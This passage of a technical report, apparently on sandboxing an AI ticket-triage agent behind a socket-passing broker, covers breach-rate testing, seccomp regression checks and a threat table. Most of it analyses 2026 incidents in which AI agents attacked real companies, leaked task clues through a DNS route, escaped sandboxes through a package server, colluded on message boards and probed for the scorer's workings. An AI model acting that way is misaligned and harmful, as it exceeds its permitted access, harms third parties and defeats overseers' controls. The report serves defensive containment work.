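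Suppose 300 runs produce no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who report operations without complications. For more than 30 cases, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of cases, which is again 1% here.

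That is a weak assurance against a persistent attacker. If 1% of hostile tickets caused a breach, 200 of them would have an 87% chance of causing at least one. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean runs.

The runs also have to be independent. If the tester wrote 30 tickets and ran each ten times, and the ten runs of a ticket always ended the same way, there were only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 9.5%. The bound also covers only the model, settings and kinds of attack in the test, and a real attacker can look for a ticket unlike any that the tester wrote.

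The bound is an upper limit on the breach rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds as a conservative choice in later decisions may backfire. For example, a design with 300 clean runs has a bound of 1% and one with 3,000 has a bound of 0.1%, but the second may just have been tested more. The paper recommends using all the available information, which here includes the fixed tests. If they all passed, the rate of direct connections to a canary is probably far below 1%, but they are much weaker evidence about leaks through permitted text.

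### Testing again after updates

An update can break the isolation without any change to the daemon. *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* describes how the `open` function in glibc, the standard C library on Linux, used to make the system call of the same name but has called `openat` since version 2.26. After that update, a filter that permitted `open` but not `openat` would have stopped the program from opening files, which a test of permitted actions would catch. If the filter instead forbade only `open`, the program could have opened files without any visible sign that the filter had failed, and only a test of the forbidden action would catch that. This is another reason to list the permitted calls rather than the forbidden ones, as Arch Linux's manual recommends.

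The test program should therefore attempt each action both through the library and by system call number. Each newly reported bypass should also become a test, since any test that tried only `connect` would have missed the Fast Open gap in Landlock. Similarly, when FreeBSD's developers restricted more socket operations in capability mode, Johnston added regression tests for the change. FreeBSD's tests also contain a check that the developers switched off because they had disabled the corresponding kernel change. A company that switches off a check this way should have its test report list it as skipped, so that nobody counts it as passed.

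The company needs a way to detect changes. According to capOS (2026), the project keeps a record of each build and has a command that compares two records. The comparison fails if the compiler, tools or operating system differs. A separate mode for reviewing new code accepts changes to the source but still fails if the build environment has changed.

For the triage daemon, the simplest rule is to run the fixed tests at every boot and after every update to the kernel, the C library, the language runtime, systemd or the broker. They should take seconds, and the service manager can block the sidecar from starting until they pass. Runs with the real agent take longer and cost money, so the company might repeat them only when the model, its instructions or its tools change.

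### The code that the company still has to trust

The isolation depends on everything in the list below. The list omits the sidecar's code, its libraries and the model because the tests treat the sidecar as hostile.

| Trusted part | What it has to do | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Enforce the restrictions and keep processes apart | An unknown flaw that an intruder can reach through a permitted call |
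| Launcher and service manager | Apply every control before the sidecar starts | A failure that the tester did not cause |
| Broker and its TLS library | Choose and authenticate peers, and relay data | A bug that only unusual input triggers |
| Configuration, and the people who edit it | Name the right peers | A valid address for the wrong service |
| Model gateway, ticket database and the program in front of it | Refuse requests that reach further | A feature that a later version adds |
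| Monitoring | Supply the right ticket number for each alarm | False alarms that an attacker sets off |
| Processor and any hypervisor | Keep one program's memory from another | Leaks through timing and other side effects |

capOS lists hardware leaks such as Spectre as a remaining risk both for its native programs and for WebAssembly ones, so adding a software sandbox does not remove them.

The company has the most control over the broker because it writes the code. capOS keeps much of its security logic in separate libraries, which the developers can run on an ordinary computer under random-input tests and proof tools. The triage broker's message parser and address checks could be separated in the same way, but according to capOS's *Current Status*, this kind of checking does not yet cover every trust boundary there. The company can also keep the broker small, though each typed operation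 or protocol check it adds to protect a peer makes that harder.

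## Which agent incidents the design would have stopped

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had acted on outside systems in ways nobody had authorised. None of the agents worked behind a broker, so any judgement about whether passed sockets would have stopped them is an inference from the network access each organisation described. Unlike the triage daemon, most of the agents had been told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse.

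### Internet access left on by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs for signs that the company's model, Claude, had reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said there was no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other and left it on.

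In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. Claude attacked the company that owned the domain and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last run, Claude scanned about 9,000 hosts and broke into one company's application.

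All of this harm required connections to destinations that the model chose, so passed sockets would probably have prevented it if the broker had connected only to the simulated machines. The PyPI case is the least certain because an agent may have a good reason to install Python packages. If the broker had passed a socket to the real registry, Claude could have tried to publish there, but it would have had no connection to the email provider whose account it used to register.

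The models' own judgement was a poor safeguard. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the third model, an internal research version, stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

### What a configuration error would do to a broker

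A setup mistake caused Anthropic's incidents, and a broker can be set up incorrectly too. A missing entry does the least harm because the broker stops with an error. A wrong entry is worse, but it connects the agent to one wrong peer rather than the whole internet.

A wrong entry could arise from a name clash like the one in Anthropic's tests. If a tester lists the fictional company by name and the broker looks up that name in public DNS, the broker gets the real company's address and connects the agent to it. Checking the TLS certificate may not help, because the real company can have a valid certificate for that name. The address check would catch the mistake if all the simulated machines have private addresses and the broker refuses any others.

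The most harmful mistake is a launcher that applies no restrictions, because the sidecar then has all of its machine's network access and can bypass the broker. The empty namespace and the seccomp filter back each other up, but a company could lose both on every machine by deploying a faulty service file.

Irregular's error affected more than one customer. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model attacked a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A mistake in a broker configuration shared by many sidecars would likewise affect more than one of them.

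Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped. Trial runs with the model are a poor way to check. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate was probably higher in the misconfigured environments, but a few hundred runs might still have shown nothing. A fixed program that tries to connect to a canary would have succeeded on its first attempt and exposed the mistake.

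### Internet access left on by choice

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

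So nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included at least one such action. This isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would take such actions elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

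These actions all relied on outside services that the agents had picked. If the broker had passed sockets only to the simulated network and an internal store of tools, the agents could not have reached those services. If the broker had passed a socket to GitHub as the source of tools, the design would have stopped much less. The agent could still have submitted the malicious code there, and other agents could still have read its messages. The agent would have lost access to the separate service it used to send files to people, and to Tor, the anonymity network it used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

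According to OpenAI, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions was to use a public tunnelling service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, although this did not work as the model intended. A ban on listening for incoming connections would be a weak defence alone, because a program joins such a service through an outgoing connection. Passing the agent only connected sockets would probably have prevented this, since it would have had no connection to the tunnelling service.

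### One route that the restrictions missed

OpenAI reported a different kind of failure in a training run on 20 September 2026. The agent was asked to find information about a person who had published a blog post. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report, the agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. A proxy blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but the environment's host name lookup service could still reach the internet, and the agent used it to exchange messages with an outside chatbot. After a successful trial, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

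The broker design would very probably have prevented the agent's exchange with the chatbot, a destination the agent chose itself. The broker does all the name lookups, so the sidecar has no connection to the lookup service and cannot create a socket to reach it. The stored copy of the web is a single known peer, so it suits a passed socket well. However, the server holding that copy must not look up names from the agent's requests, because that could reopen the same route.

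OpenAI has since blocked the route at two independent layers, either of which would have been enough, and limited lookups to a list of names. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The triage daemon's fixed test program checks this kind of assumption.

Stopping the agent also took longer than OpenAI expected. The run did not stop automatically, and staff ended it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. With a relay, they could have cut the agent's connections at once and dealt with the run afterwards. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

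### An attack through a permitted peer

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is a much weaker case for passed sockets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. They had no direct internet access, but could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran for its research systems. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

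The agents needed to reach outside destinations to do this harm, and they did so through a package server they had permission to use. If the broker had passed each agent a socket connected to that server, the first step out would probably have worked just as well. OpenAI's restrictions on direct connections blocked at least one attempt. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but failed. It then got out through the package server.

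In that attempt, the agent had full control of the virtual machine, so it could have removed any restrictions that the machine's own kernel enforced and taken over a broker running on it. The control that refused the connection still worked. A company that expects attacks this strong should therefore also block outgoing traffic at a point outside the machine that runs the sidecar.

The better remedy for the first step is a package store that holds a fixed set of software and cannot connect to anything. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the agents' environment after the break-in. It is now limiting outgoing traffic to approved destinations, and isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

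The package server also let agents communicate when they should have been working separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The permissions agents needed to install packages were enough to let them post on the main board.

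Giving the agents connected sockets would not have stopped the message board, because every agent's socket would have led to the same server. To prevent it, the company could give each agent its own package store, or a shared one that no agent can change. The shared store would also have to hide which packages other agents have downloaded, because agents could use their downloads to send short messages.

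It is unclear whether the design would have stopped a second incident. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that coordinated by writing thousands of messages on a public wiki. Passed sockets would have prevented this if the agents chose the wiki themselves and connected to it directly, but not if they reached it through a service they had permission to use, because they would still have had a socket connected to that service.

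The two investigations of the Hugging Face attack disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts but relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they say such agents are often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's technical report, so the account of the network path comes from OpenAI's investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate that investigation's key findings.

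*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also later updated its public description of the incident to say that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its Astra model was not involved. On 3 August, Anthropic corrected its own post, but only to fix the name of the test in OpenAI's incident. None of these changes affects the verdicts on whether passing connected sockets would have stopped the incidents.

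### Attacks on OpenAI's own network

The agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to find which services are running. Staff linked the sweep to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

With passed sockets, the sidecar's restrictions would have blocked the sweep if it started inside the sandbox, but not if it started on the package server. They could also have made a sweep from the sandbox easier to recognise, because the sidecar normally makes no `connect` calls that could hide thousands of refused ones.

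On 19 July, agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines and used cloud credentials they found there to create load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed some internal systems. By then the agents were acting from machines outside their sandboxes, so restrictions on the original processes would no longer have stopped them.

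### Whether the tasks needed open destinations

Passed sockets would probably have prevented the harm in Anthropic's and AISI's tests, but those organisations should have chosen a different control. In the capture-the-flag exercises, the agents had to find vulnerable machines on a simulated network, so they needed to scan it and open many connections. A broker that passed a socket for each attempt would have interfered with the test. The exercises did not need the internet, so an isolated virtual network containing only the simulated machines would have suited them better. Like a correctly enforced allowlist, it would also have kept the agents away from real companies.

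AISI's test needed open internet access only for realism. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were not necessary to complete the task. The exercise could have run with a store of common tools instead, though it would have measured less of what an attacker with full internet access could do. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks.

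ExploitGym could also have run with two known peers, the package store and the target software. Some of its tasks may have been impossible regardless of network access. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Some training tasks needed a destination that the agents could not reach. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive, but had blocked the agent's internet access. After a long search for another way, the agent tried and failed to reach outside resources through the package server. OpenAI later found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when they lacked tools or internet access they expected to have.

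Passed sockets would have left that agent equally stuck. Refusing new destinations can therefore lead a persistent agent to attack the peers it is already connected to, which is another reason to restrict those peers. The triage daemon could get stuck the same way if a customer's ticket links to a log file on an outside site. Its instructions should let it report that it can't read the file.

### Threats and the effect of passed sockets

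The third column of the table is inferred from the network access the organisations reported. It assumes the sidecar's restrictions are in force and the broker is configured correctly.

| Threat | Case from 2026 | Effect of passed sockets | Further protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New destinations | Claude's attacks on three organisations | Prevent them | Address checks in the broker, and tests with a canary |
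| Unexpected listeners | GPT-5.6 Sol's tunnel, and the load balancers at OpenAI | Prevent the tunnel, but make no difference to the load balancers | No cloud credentials within the sidecar's reach |
| Internal network scanning | The port sweep at OpenAI | Prevent a scan from the sidecar, but not from a compromised peer | A firewall around each peer |
| Misuse of a permitted peer | The package server that agents used to reach the internet | Make no difference | A peer that offers few operations and cannot connect elsewhere |
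| Data leakage | The clues that an agent sent to an outside chatbot | Reduce it, because only the permitted connections remain | Limits on what the sidecar can read and send |
| Collusion through a shared service | The message board used by about 1,200 agents | Make no difference if the agents share a peer | A separate copy of the service for each agent |
| Kernel or broker compromise | An agent's takeover of the virtual machine around its sandbox | Offer no protection once the kernel or broker has fallen | A block on outgoing traffic outside the machine |
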